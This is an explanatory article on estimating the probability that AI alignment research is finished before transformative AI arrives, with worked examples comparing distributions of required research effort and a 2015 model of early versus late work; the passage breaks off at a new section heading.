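# The Probability That Alignment Research Is Finished Before Transformative AI: How the Calculation Works

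## The question, the formula and a first worked example

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, including systems more capable than those people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many alignment researchers regard its arrival as their deadline, because methods for keeping such systems safe are most useful before anyone deploys them. Whether the research finishes in time depends on how much work the problem takes, how much work people will have done by each future date, and when transformative AI arrives. A short calculation combines estimates of all three into the probability that the research finishes first.

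The arithmetic fits in a spreadsheet. Most of the difficulty lies in the inputs, which are very uncertain, and in carrying that uncertainty through to the result. A forecaster who replaces each uncertain input with a single best guess can conclude that alignment research will certainly not be finished before transformative AI, even when their beliefs imply a better than one in three chance that it will.

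### The quantities involved

The arrival date of transformative AI is T, and the timeline is the probability distribution of T. The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser warns that most people who read the definition underestimate how large a change it describes. Popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. He adds in a note that his organisation's forecasts concern the point at which such an impact is more or less locked in, which may come well before anyone feels it in full. The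 earlier point matters for alignment because the research has to be ready when developers deploy the systems that cause the change.

The required effort, D, is the total number of researcher-years needed for alignment to count as solved. A researcher-year is one year of full-time work by one alignment researcher of standard productivity. D is a single number, but nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a well-known chart of how hard alignment might be, with marks for trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, the P versus NP problem (a famous open question in mathematics) and impossible. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes a world in which the problem is no harder than the steam engine, but argues that researchers have seen little evidence against the Apollo level.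 *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and that Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took 3.3 to 3.7 million. Both figures are rough because a language model compiled them. Even so, anyone who takes both marks seriously is considering values of D that differ by more than a factor of 100.

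Cumulative effort, E(t), is the total number of researcher-years that people have spent on alignment up to date t. The completion probability, P, is the probability that cumulative effort at the arrival date, T, is at least the required effort, D, or P = Pr(D ≤ E(T)).

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts by assuming that transformative AI arrives at a known date t. By then, researchers will have put in E(t) researcher-years, and they will have finished if D is at most E(t). Let F be the cumulative distribution function of D, so that F(x) is the probability that D is at most x. The probability that they have finished by date t is then F(E(t)).

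The real date is uncertain, so the next step is to average over dates. With a handful of possible dates t₁, t₂, … that have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the result is

P = p₁ F(E(t₁)) + p₂ F(E(t₂)) + …

With a continuous timeline whose probability density is f, the sum becomes an integral:

P = ∫ f(t) F(E(t)) dt

In words, P is the average, over arrival dates, of the chance that the work done by that date is enough.

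Reliability engineers use the same integral and call it stress-strength reliability. A component has a random strength, faces a random stress, and works as long as its strength exceeds the stress. *On an Induced Distribution and its Statistical Properties* (2020) mentions rocket motors, ceramic components, aircraft structures and concrete pressure vessels as applications. It derives the formula the same way, by fixing the strength at one value, taking the probability that the stress falls below it, and then integrating over all possible strengths. For alignment, the effort accumulated by the arrival date corresponds to strength, and D corresponds to stress.

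The engineering version assumes that strength and stress are independent. *Shiha Distribution* (2026), which proposes a new distribution for reliability and environmental data, includes this assumption in its definition. The alignment version needs the same condition. The term inside the integral is the probability that D is at most E(t) *given* that transformative AI arrives at t, and a forecaster can replace it with F(E(t)) only if learning the arrival date would not change their beliefs about D. Someone who expects early systems to be easier to align than late ones has to use a joint distribution for D and T instead.

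The formula also takes E(t) as a known curve. A forecaster who is unsure about future hiring can still use it by computing P for several curves and averaging the results, provided that hiring is independent of the other two quantities.

### The threshold assumption

The idea of a required effort is a simplification. The Global Priorities Project, a research group that studied how to choose between the world's problems, described it in a 2014 essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The essay assumes that a problem is solved when the resources spent on it reach a critical threshold D, and that none of it is solved before then. It deals with one-off problems, especially research questions, which need to be answered only once. Early progress on such problems is a poor guide to how much remains, since one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty. The essay acknowledges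 that a fixed threshold ignores luck and differences between one unit of resources and the next.

If D were known, a graph of the chance of success against effort would be a single step from zero to one at D. Uncertainty about D spreads the step out. Suppose a forecaster thinks D is equally likely to be 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 researcher-years. The chance of success starts at zero and rises to a third once effort passes 5,000, two thirds after 50,000 and one after 500,000. With thousands of possible values, the small steps merge into a smooth curve, which is F. F describes the forecaster's beliefs, not how much of the work is complete. At a level of effort where F is 40%, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that alignment is entirely solved and a 60% chance that it is not solved at all.

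Alignment may fit this picture badly. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes safety work in most fields as adding layers of precautions and patching holes until the result is safe enough. Its author expects AI safety to look more like nuclear or air safety than like cryptography. If so, unfinished work still has value, and D is the point where the remaining risk drops to a level someone has chosen as acceptable.

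Forecasters can define "finished" in several ways. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent AI agents, become able to safely elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities, and gain access to the benefits without rogue AI systems ending up in control. He distinguishes this from stricter standards, such as knowing how to keep even the most powerful possible systems safe, or being secure against a loss of control forever. He also sees a case for a more modest milestone, which is getting safe help from systems that are not superintelligent but can still do a lot to improve AI safety. Each standard has its own D, and the differences could be large, so a completion probability means little until the forecaster says which standard it refers to. Carlsmith also lists ways to avoid the danger without solving the problem,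 the simplest being not to build superintelligent agents. So 1 − P is the probability that the research is unfinished, and reading it as the probability of catastrophe requires a further assumption.

### The baseline example

The following inputs are invented for illustration. Alignment researchers have so far put in 2,000 researcher-years. They now add 1,000 a year, and this rate grows at a continuous 20% a year (about 22% from one year to the next). Adding up the growing yearly effort gives

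E(t) = 2,000 + 5,000 (e^(0.2t) − 1)

where t is the number of years from now, and the 5,000 is the current rate of 1,000 divided by the growth rate of 0.2.

The required effort has a log-uniform distribution between 2,000 and 2,000,000 researcher-years, which means that every doubling within the range has the same probability. D is as likely to lie between 2,000 and 4,000 as between 1,000,000 and 2,000,000. The lower limit equals the effort already spent, since alignment is not solved yet. Within the range,

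F(x) = ln(x / 2,000) / ln(1,000)

The range contains almost exactly ten doublings, so each doubling of cumulative effort raises the chance of completion by ten percentage points. Transformative AI arrives in 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities of 20, 30, 30 and 20%.

For arrival in five years, e^(0.2 × 5) is 2.718, so cumulative effort is 2,000 + 5,000 × 1.718, or about 10,590 researcher-years. That is 5.3 times the lower limit, and ln(5.3) / ln(1,000) is 0.24. The table shows the same calculation for all four dates.

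| Arrival | Probability | Cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Chance that this is enough | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 4,460 | 12% | 2.3 points |
| 5 years | 30% | 10,590 | 24% | 7.2 points |
| 10 years | 30% | 33,900 | 41% | 12.3 points |
| 20 years | 20% | 270,000 | 71% | 14.2 points |
| All dates | 100% | | | about 36% |

The probability that alignment research is finished before transformative AI arrives is about 36%. Nearly two fifths of that comes from the case where AI arrives in 20 years, although that case has only a one-in-five chance. It also depends on the most speculative part of the projection, in which the field grows from 1,000 full-time researchers today to around 55,000 after 20 years.

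### What a researcher-year measures

A headcount gives a first-year student the same weight as a leading scientist. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, instead uses quality-adjusted research years to compare programmes that bring people into the field. One unit is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. That topic is the study of how models perform on inputs designed to make them fail. Multipliers convert other people's time into this unit. The multiplier for ability is the number of hours of an average researcher's work that the analyst would trade for one hour of the given researcher's work. A scientist whom the analyst rates at half the average ability, working on a topic of twice the standard relevance, contributes one unit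 a year.

The main requirement for calculating the completion probability, P, is that D and E(t) use the same unit. If a forecaster estimates D in years of first-rate work on the central difficulties but measures E(t) by counting everyone with "safety" in their job title, P will be too high.

The Center's unit also discounts for time, and this part does not carry over well. By default, it values research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today. At that rate, six research years in eight years' time are worth one now. In the baseline example, the discount slightly more than cancels the growth of the field. It reduces the total after 20 years from 270,000 units to about 18,000, and P falls from 36% to 21%. Most of that fall comes from counting the same thing twice. The Center's main argument for the discount is that early work in a young subfield attracts more researchers later,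 and E(t) already includes those researchers. It therefore seems better to keep the multipliers for ability and relevance and leave out the discount, unless there is a separate reason to think later work is less useful. Some people think later work is more useful, because later researchers will have more advanced models to study.

Even after adjusting for quality, the unit counts a thousand people working for one year the same as one person working for a thousand years. If the solution needs decades of thought by a few people who cannot divide the work among colleagues, elapsed time matters more than the total amount of work, and P will be too high for a fast-growing field.

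### Why single figures mislead

Comparing single best guesses instead of full distributions can mislead badly, because the best guess depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In the baseline example, the median of D is about 63,000 researcher-years and its mean is about 289,000. The mean effort at arrival, weighting the four dates by their probabilities, is about 68,000. The median effort is any value from 10,590 to 33,900, because exactly half of the probability lies at five years or sooner.

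| Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Full distributions of D and T | 36% |
| Median D, full timeline | 20% |
| Mean D, full timeline | 0% |
| Median effort against median D | "No" |
| Mean effort against median D | "Yes" |
| Full distribution of D, mean effort | 51% |

All six rows use the same beliefs. The third row shows zero because a few enormous values pull the mean of a log-uniform distribution far up its range; D has a 72% chance of being smaller than its own mean. Even the largest effort in the example, 270,000 researcher-years, falls just short of the mean of 289,000, so the shortcut gives failure at every date, including the one at which the full calculation gives a 71% chance of success. The "yes" in the fifth row has a similar cause, but in the effort rather than in D. Arrival in 20 years raises the mean effort above what researchers will have done at any of the other three dates.

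Fixing D also limits the possible answers. With four arrival dates, any single value of D gives a P of 100, 80, 50, 20 or 0%, depending on how many of the dates come too early. A forecaster with a D of 34,500 gets 20%, and one with a D of 33,500 gets 50%, though no one could defend choosing one value of D over the other. Averaging the five answers, each weighted by the probability that D falls in the corresponding range, gives 36% again.

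Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, traced a well-known puzzle in astronomy to this kind of error. The galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life ought to be common, yet nobody has observed any beyond Earth. Calculations of how many civilisations to expect usually multiply a series of factors, with one best guess for each, and the three researchers point out that this implicitly treats every factor as certain. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so the probability that a galaxy of 100 billion stars has no intelligent life is about 4 in 10^44. Repeatedly drawing the nine factors at random from their ranges instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

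They then recombined published estimates of the real factors at random. The resulting number of detectable civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% of the probability lay below one. Neither the mean nor the median shows that 30%, just as neither the mean nor the median of D shows the 36% in the baseline example, because you can't work out from an average how much probability lies on one side of a given value.

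Discussions of alignment still commonly use single-figure calculations. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* contains one, which its author calls a back-of-an-envelope estimate. The author guesses that the field has done about 10% of the work, or perhaps 20% if one ignores the more routine parts. At 20% growth a year, the total done will be about two and a half times as large in five years, or 25 or 50% of the work. The author concludes that the field will "very likely not" finish by then.

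If a field has done 10% of the work, its D is ten times the effort so far. If that figure is only the median of a log-uniform distribution that starts at the effort already spent, the top of the range is a hundred times that effort, and the chance of finishing in five years is ln(2.5) / ln(100), or about 20%. With a guess that 20% of the work is done, the same method gives a 28% chance. These ranges are illustrative, and on them "probably not" would be a fairer summary than "very likely not". But the author also reports being "rather certain" that the field is not 40% done. At 40%, D is exactly two and a half times the effort so far, which is what five years of growth would deliver. Anyone who shares that certainty can keep "very likely not", because that conclusion rests on the belief about the low end of D and hardly depends on the central guess of 10%.

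## A 2014 model of problems of unknown difficulty, and the choice of distribution for required effort

The baseline result of 36% depends on giving D a log-uniform distribution. The argument for that choice comes from the Global Priorities Project essay that also supplied the idea of a fixed threshold. In it, Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted to compare the value of work on problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within an order of magnitude, such as fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture (an open question about prime numbers) and machine superintelligence. He first worked out what a forecaster who knows essentially nothing about a problem should believe about its difficulty, then proposed a simpler distribution for everyday use.

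### From ignorance of scale to a Pareto distribution

Someone with no idea of a problem's scale has no reason to prefer one unit of effort over another, so switching from researcher-years to researcher-months should leave the form of their beliefs unchanged. Only a power law has this property, so the probability density of the required effort D must be proportional to 1/D^(1+α) for some number α. This is not yet a proper distribution over all positive values, because the density grows so fast near zero that its integral is infinite.

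Failure so far removes the difficulty. If researchers have put in z units of effort without solving the problem, D must be greater than z. Deleting everything below z and rescaling the rest leaves a Pareto distribution, for which

F(x) = 1 − (z/x)^α

when x is at least z. The number α is the shape parameter, and a smaller α means a thicker upper tail. The formula depends only on the ratio of x to z, so doubling the total effort always has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however much work has already failed. That chance is 50% if α is 1, and 13% if α is 0.2.

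The argument does not give a value for α. Cotton-Barratt hoped someone might estimate it from a very broad class of solved problems. Without such an estimate, the Pareto distribution gives little guidance, as the baseline example shows when D follows one starting at 2,000.

| Shape parameter | Median of D (researcher-years) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 64,000 | 37% |
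| 0.1 | 2,048,000 | 21% |

Real forecasters also know more than this derivation assumes. A Pareto distribution gives some chance of a solution at any moment, but people working on a problem can often tell that they are far from one. The distribution also assumes that every problem is solvable, though some are not.

### The log-uniform box

Cotton-Barratt therefore gave up on writing down the exact distribution and asked what any reasonable one would look like. As a test for deep ignorance, he proposed that there should be no X for which the forecaster gives more than a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X, though he accepted that others might prefer a stricter or looser figure. If the forecaster's beliefs pass this test and have no special features, their distribution on a logarithmic scale is a smooth, wide hump with a single peak. A flat-topped box approximates this shape fairly well.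 In his illustration, the two differ by little more than a factor of two over the central range.

A flat box on a logarithmic scale is a log-uniform distribution. If it runs from x to y, then

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

This is the F of the baseline example, with x at 2,000 and y at 2,000,000. The baseline narrowly fails the 30% test because it spans three factors of ten and gives each 33%. Passing would take an upper limit of about 4.3 million researcher-years, which would lower P to 32%. But the test applies to what a forecaster believes before any work starts. Someone who began with a log-uniform range from 1 to 2,000,000 would pass the test, since they gave each factor of ten only 16%. After 2,000 researcher-years without a solution, they would rule out the part of the range below 2,000, which would leave them with the baseline distribution.

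The same deletion changes the value of further work. Before anyone has started, the extra chance of success from one more unit of effort at z is 1/(z ln(y/x)). Once z units have failed, it becomes

1 / (z ln(y/z))

and for a Pareto distribution the corresponding figure is α/z. In the baseline example, the next researcher-year has about a 1 in 13,800 chance of completing the solution under the box, and a 1 in 10,000 chance under a Pareto with a shape of 0.2. Cotton-Barratt stressed how alike the two expressions are. Each is 1/z times a factor for how hard the problem is, and he thought people would find an upper limit y easier to estimate than a shape parameter.

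The two distributions give different predictions after a long run of failure. Under the Pareto, the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem keeps falling as 1/z. Under the box, it falls until effort reaches y/e, about 37% of the upper limit, and then rises, because the box assumes a solution by y. In the baseline example that turning point is about 736,000 researcher-years, well beyond the 270,000 that the field reaches in 20 years. A forecaster who projected effort past the turning point would need a good reason to believe in the upper limit.

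Both updates assume that researchers would recognise success if they achieved it. Alignment may not fully meet this condition, because a method could work without anyone being able to confirm it.

A follow-up paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), combined the box with exponentially growing funding. Total spending to date then grows at the same rate as yearly spending, so each year until the end of the box is equally likely to be the one in which the solution arrives. The baseline example settles into this pattern in later years, at about 2.9 percentage points a year. The early years add more (6.4 points in the first) because the field has done only 2,000 researcher-years of work so far, less than the 5,000 that a long history of 20% growth would have produced.

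### Where the box fails

Cotton-Barratt described two situations in which a forecaster should not use a box even when very unsure of D. In one, part of the problem is of unknown difficulty and the rest is predictable, repetitive work. The predictable work sets a minimum for the total effort, and the probability may be concentrated just above it. Suppose alignment needs the baseline's uncertain amount of work plus 8,000 researcher-years of routine testing. The chance of finishing within two years falls from 12% to zero and P falls from 36% to 26%, but the chance of finishing within 20 years stays at about 71%.

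In the other situation, someone already knows a slow but reliable way to solve the problem, and the uncertainty is about whether a faster one exists. The distribution then has a spike at the effort the slow method requires. If a reliable method for alignment took 100,000 researcher-years, the baseline's probability above that figure, about 43%, would all move down to it. P would rise to 42%, and the whole increase would come from the case where transformative AI arrives in 20 years.

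He also admitted that the box gives too much probability to finishing in the immediate future. Even someone with no idea how hard fusion is can be nearly sure that another $100 today will not finish the job. He thought this did little harm because he was estimating the value of extra funding, which is hardly affected by the stretch where nobody expects a solution. That reasoning doesn't apply to the completion probability. If transformative AI might arrive in two years, the chance of finishing within two years enters P directly, and the arrivals at two and five years contribute 9.5 of the baseline's 36 points.

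### The baseline example with other shapes

One of the open questions at the end of the follow-up essay is how a lognormal distribution would change the results. The table shows this for the baseline example, along with results for some other distributions. The first four rows all have a median near 63,000 researcher-years, so they differ only in how they spread probability around it.

| Distribution of D | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | P |
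|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 2,000 to 2,000,000 | 12% | 24% | 41% | 71% | 36% |
| Lognormal, cut off below 2,000 | 6% | 16% | 35% | 74% | 31% |
| Pareto, shape 0.2 | 15% | 28% | 43% | 63% | 37% |
| Uniform, 2,000 to 124,500 | 2% | 7% | 26% | 100% | 30% |
| Uniform, 2,000 to 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 13% | 3% |

The lognormal has the same 10th and 90th percentiles as the log-uniform, about 4,000 and 1,000,000. About 5% of it lies below 2,000, a range already ruled out because that much effort has failed to solve the problem, so the calculation deletes that part and rescales the rest. This raises the median to about 73,000, and simulations that omit the step give a higher P. Because the logarithm of D follows a bell curve, the probability is concentrated in the middle of the range. The doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 gets 5%, half of what it gets under the log-uniform, while a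 doubling centred on 63,000 gets nearly 14%. P is five points lower than under the log-uniform because, if transformative AI arrives early, the research can finish first only if D is near the low end of the range.

The Pareto gives the most probability to values just above the effort already spent. The first doubling of that effort gets 13% of the probability, the second gets 11%, and each later one gets 13% less than the one before. Compared with the log-uniform, this raises the chance of finishing by the early dates. The Pareto gives a lower chance at 20 years, because a quarter of its probability lies above 2,000,000 researcher-years, where the log-uniform has none. The increase and the decrease nearly cancel. With any shape parameter of 1 or less, the Pareto also has an infinite mean, so replacing D with its mean would give a P of zero.

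The uniform distribution spreads probability evenly over researcher-years of effort, up to a maximum. For the median to be 63,000, that maximum must be about 124,500, which leaves only a 1.6% chance of success in the first doubling of effort. Success is then nearly impossible if transformative AI arrives in two years and certain if it arrives in 20. Two thirds of the distribution's 30% probability of finishing in time comes from the 20-year date, so its agreement with the lognormal's 31% is a coincidence.

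Stretching the uniform distribution over the whole baseline range lowers P to 3%. A forecaster who has decided that D is "somewhere between two thousand and two million" could easily do this by accident, by entering a uniform distribution in a spreadsheet as the neutral option. But 90% of that distribution lies between 200,000 and 2,000,000, which implies near certainty about the order of magnitude and fails the test for deep ignorance by a factor of three.

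### Arrival in the near future

The totals for the four matched shapes differ by only seven percentage points. At two years, however, the Pareto's probability is more than seven times the uniform's and more than twice the lognormal's. By ten years, the highest probability is less than twice the lowest. The gap in percentage points is widest at 20 years, but only because the uniform distribution has ended by then.

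Shape has this effect because curves with the same median have to agree only near that median, 63,000 researcher-years, which the field takes about 13 years to reach. After two years the field has reached 4,460, and the result at that point depends on how much probability D has between 2,000 and 4,460, which the median gives almost no information about. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore spend less time on a central estimate of D and more on its lowest plausible values, meaning the effort at which they would give alignment a 5% or 10% chance of being solved.

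The idea of using a Pareto distribution came from *Predicting AGI* (2013), by Fallenstein and Mennen, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with a broad range of human-level abilities. Its main quantity is the time until researchers can see how much further they have to go. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the paper's conclusion is that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. The two-year column shows the same effect for alignment. A crash effort before an early arrival has a modest chance of success if D has a Pareto distribution, but almost none if D has a uniform one.

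### The width of the range

A forecaster who uses the log-uniform distribution has to choose an upper limit. Raising it from 2,000,000 to 200,000,000, with the lower limit kept at 2,000, widens the range from three orders of magnitude to five and reduces P from 36% to 22%. P falls to three fifths of its earlier value because each doubling of effort now has three fifths of its former probability, and the projected effort stays inside the range at every date. With four orders of magnitude, P is 27%. With two, it is 53%, slightly less than proportional scaling would give, because the effort projected for 20 years exceeds the upper limit.

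In the follow-up, Cotton-Barratt found it reassuring that the answer depends on the logarithm of the upper limit, because the upper limit involves the most guesswork and the logarithm reduces the effect of an error in it. Here a hundredfold error changes the answer by 14 points, which is modest for an error of that size but larger than any difference between the four matched shapes. Those shapes had the same median, though, while raising the upper limit a hundredfold also raises the median, from 63,000 to 632,000. Most forecasters would accept this, because people who decide that D could be far larger than they had thought usually also think their old central estimate was too low.

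One of his own illustrations is more cautious than a box that ends in certain success. It gives researchers a 50% chance of finding a solution before they have done a thousand times as much work as they have so far. Spreading that chance evenly over the doublings halves every figure in the baseline calculation and gives a P of 18%.

If there is a probability u that no amount of effort would suffice, P is multiplied by 1 − u. This assumes that F describes D only in the cases where alignment is solvable. If u is 20%, the baseline falls from 36% to 29%.

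### Treating researcher-years as trials

Another way to build a distribution when the difficulty is unknown and nobody has yet succeeded is to treat past work as a series of failed attempts. Davidson (2021) did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

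He started with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of an event that has not happened yet. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after 64 years of AI research without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 66. But at the start of the field in 1956, the rule would have given absurdly high chances of AGI, 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years.

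Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N, and a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how quickly failures reduce that chance. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

If N is 100 and v is 1, a hundred failures halve the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. If v is 10, they reduce it only to 1 in 110. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1, because larger values make the forecaster too stubborn.

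A trial can be a calendar year or a quantity of research. Davidson defined a researcher-year trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. This definition is based on an economic model in which each such increase raises the level of technology by a constant percentage. It also assumes that each percentage step in technology is equally likely to produce AGI. A fast-growing field therefore completes more trials each year. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar-year trials and a first-year probability of 1 in 300. It rose to 8% with researcher-year trials, because AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole.

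The method carries over to D. Counting trials as 1% increases is the same as measuring effort on a logarithmic scale, and with one virtual success the distribution becomes

F(x) = ln(x/z) / (ln(x/z) + ln(m/z))

where z is the effort so far and m is the median of D. The upper tail is far thicker than a Pareto's. With the baseline's median of 63,000, a third of the probability lies above 2,000,000 researcher-years and a fifth lies above two billion. The chance of finishing is 19% at two years and 59% at 20, and P is 39%, a little above the other matched shapes.

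However, the method may not permit a median that low. With one virtual success, a forecaster who has seen effort multiply by some factor without a solution must expect, as a median, that it will multiply by at least that factor again. Alignment effort in the baseline example has grown 2,000-fold since the first researcher-year, so the median of D is at least 4,000,000 and P is at most 23%. A median of 63,000 requires starting the count after at least 63 researcher-years, on the grounds that failure before then was uninformative. Davidson's central inputs for AGI, converted into researcher-year trials and counted from the first researcher-year, give an even lower P of 11% and a median of D above a trillion researcher-years. No one should take that median literally, since it comes from combining a first-year probability of 1 in 300, which implies a median wait of three centuries, with 4.3%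 growth throughout. But it does show that a forecaster would need a first-trial probability suited to alignment, not one taken from AGI.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) similarly finds that the choice of historical comparisons makes a very large difference to the conclusions of the original application. Davidson argued that his inputs drove his results, and that another reasonable family of distributions would change the results by less than a factor of two, given the same views about difficulty and about how to update on failure. The matched totals in the baseline example (30 to 39%) fit that claim, but the two-year figures (2 to 19%) do not. His forecast covered 16 years and followed more than six decades of failure. He showed that by then a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence comes within a factor of two of his simpler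 one, although the two disagree strongly about the early years. Alignment is a younger field, and on some timelines it has only a few years left.

He also advised caution about using a Pareto distribution so early, because it assumes the same chance of success in every doubling of effort, including the first. This repeats the mistake in Laplace's rule. Someone who had used a Pareto with a shape of 0.2 since the first researcher-year would have expected a 78% chance of solving alignment within the first 2,000 researcher-years. Readers who find that far too high may also find the same distribution's 13% chance for the next doubling too high.

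### Evidence from solved problems

A commenter on the 2014 essay asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems ever had. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was not really defending the Pareto, and referred the commenter to Fallenstein and Mennen, who give three theoretical justifications. One is an argument from units like the one above. Another uses stable distributions, which keep their form when independent copies are added together. The last extends Laplace's rule to a process with an unknown rate of success. None provides data on how hard past problems turned out to be.

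The nearest thing to such a record came later, in Cotton-Barratt's *Part 4* (2015), which proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of the resources in a field produces about the same amount of progress. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially, as the law predicts. New drug approvals in the United States followed the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the depletion of easy targets might not fully explain it.

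These data are relevant to D if alignment resembles a problem picked at random from such a field. A field would show logarithmic returns if its problems were spread evenly over orders of magnitude of difficulty and researchers solved the easiest first. Logarithmic returns therefore support the box more directly than the Pareto. They are only weak evidence against a Pareto with a shape of 0.2, under which each doubling of difficulty contains 13% fewer problems than the last, because counts of discoveries are too rough to reveal such a small decline. They do count against a shape near 1, under which each doubling would contain about half as many problems as the last.

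Evidence from young fields is less favourable. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If progress in a new field followed a square-root rule and researchers solved the easiest problems first, the difficulties would be evenly spaced in researcher-years, because solving problems of difficulty 1, 2, 3, ..., n takes about n²/2 units of effort. That is the uniform distribution, which gave the lowest P in the table. This evidence is weak, since Cotton-Barratt doubted that counting contributors is a good measure of progress, and it is a big leap from a whole field to a single problem. Still, alignment is a new field, and the data on new fields do not support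 the box.

More data would be of limited help. A list of solved problems understates the upper tail because it omits unsolved problems, which tend to be the hardest. Davidson compiled 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals with a median completion time of 75 years, and he regarded the resulting constraint as weak. Even a complete list might not be enough to determine the distribution's shape. MichaelDickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted a power law to estimates for 93 global health interventions and found a reasonable match, but conceded that a lognormal might fit too. Those estimates measure the value of health programmes rather than the difficulty of research problems, but the statistical obstacle is the same.

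The reader's objection is therefore correct about the evidence, but it matters most for the shape parameter. Replacing the Pareto with a log-uniform distribution of the same median changes P by one point, while changing the Pareto's shape parameter from 0.2 to 0.5 changes P by 28 points. No record of solved problems shows which value is closer to the truth.

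## A 2015 comparison of early and late arrival, and the effect of timelines and effort growth

The distribution of D gives the chance of success at each level of effort. The level researchers reach depends on when transformative AI arrives and how fast the field grows until then. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked how uncertainty about the arrival date should affect the choice of what to work on. He wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and used AI safety as his main case.

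He considered two scenarios. In the "soon" scenario, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AGI within 20 years, and in the "later" scenario, this happens in 20 to 70 years. He chose 20 years as the cutoff because he thought the best strategies diverge around then, but a different cutoff wouldn't change the structure of the argument. He left out the chance that AGI takes longer than 70 years because current work probably matters less in that case.

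By his account, almost everyone agreed that late arrival was much more likely, which is a reason to prepare for it. But a late arrival also leaves more time to prepare, and probably more people to do the work, while only people already working can prepare for an early one. He built two models to weigh these considerations.

### The direct value of extra work

The simpler model assumes that extra work today doesn't change how much work other people do. The value of a unit of work aimed at one scenario is then the probability of that scenario, p, times the chance that the extra unit completes the solution. When difficulty is very uncertain, the probability of success rises with the logarithm of effort, so the chance that the extra unit completes the solution is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total effort, past and future, that the scenario receives before AGI arrives.

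The model also includes a relevance factor, n, which measures how useful present work will turn out to be. The idea comes from Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Ord argued that people see distant threats poorly, so someone who starts now on a problem decades away may pick the wrong part of it, or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. He found it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

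Putting the factors together gives

value of early work / value of late work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

The effort ratio is inverted because each extra unit of effort is less valuable when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios, and of a fourth used in his other model, from colleagues at the Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
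|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources by arrival, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

A probability ratio of 0.22 means that if AGI arrives within 70 years, there is an 18% chance it arrives in the first 20. Using the medians, the direct value of early work is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times that of late work. Late arrival is between four and five times as likely, but the tenfold difference in resources more than offsets this.

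The result depends heavily on the resource estimate. Replacing the median of 10 with the lowest answer, 1.4, reduces the result to 0.46 and reverses the conclusion. No other single answer reverses it when the remaining ratios stay at their medians. The resource ratio, r, is also easy to misestimate. Value depends on 1/r, so an uncertain forecaster should average 1/r rather than r. Suppose the later scenario is equally likely to receive 10,000 or 1,000,000 researcher-years. The average total is 505,000, but averaging the reciprocals gives the same value as a certain total of about 20,000. Using the ordinary average would therefore greatly exaggerate the advantage of early work.

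### When work today makes the field grow

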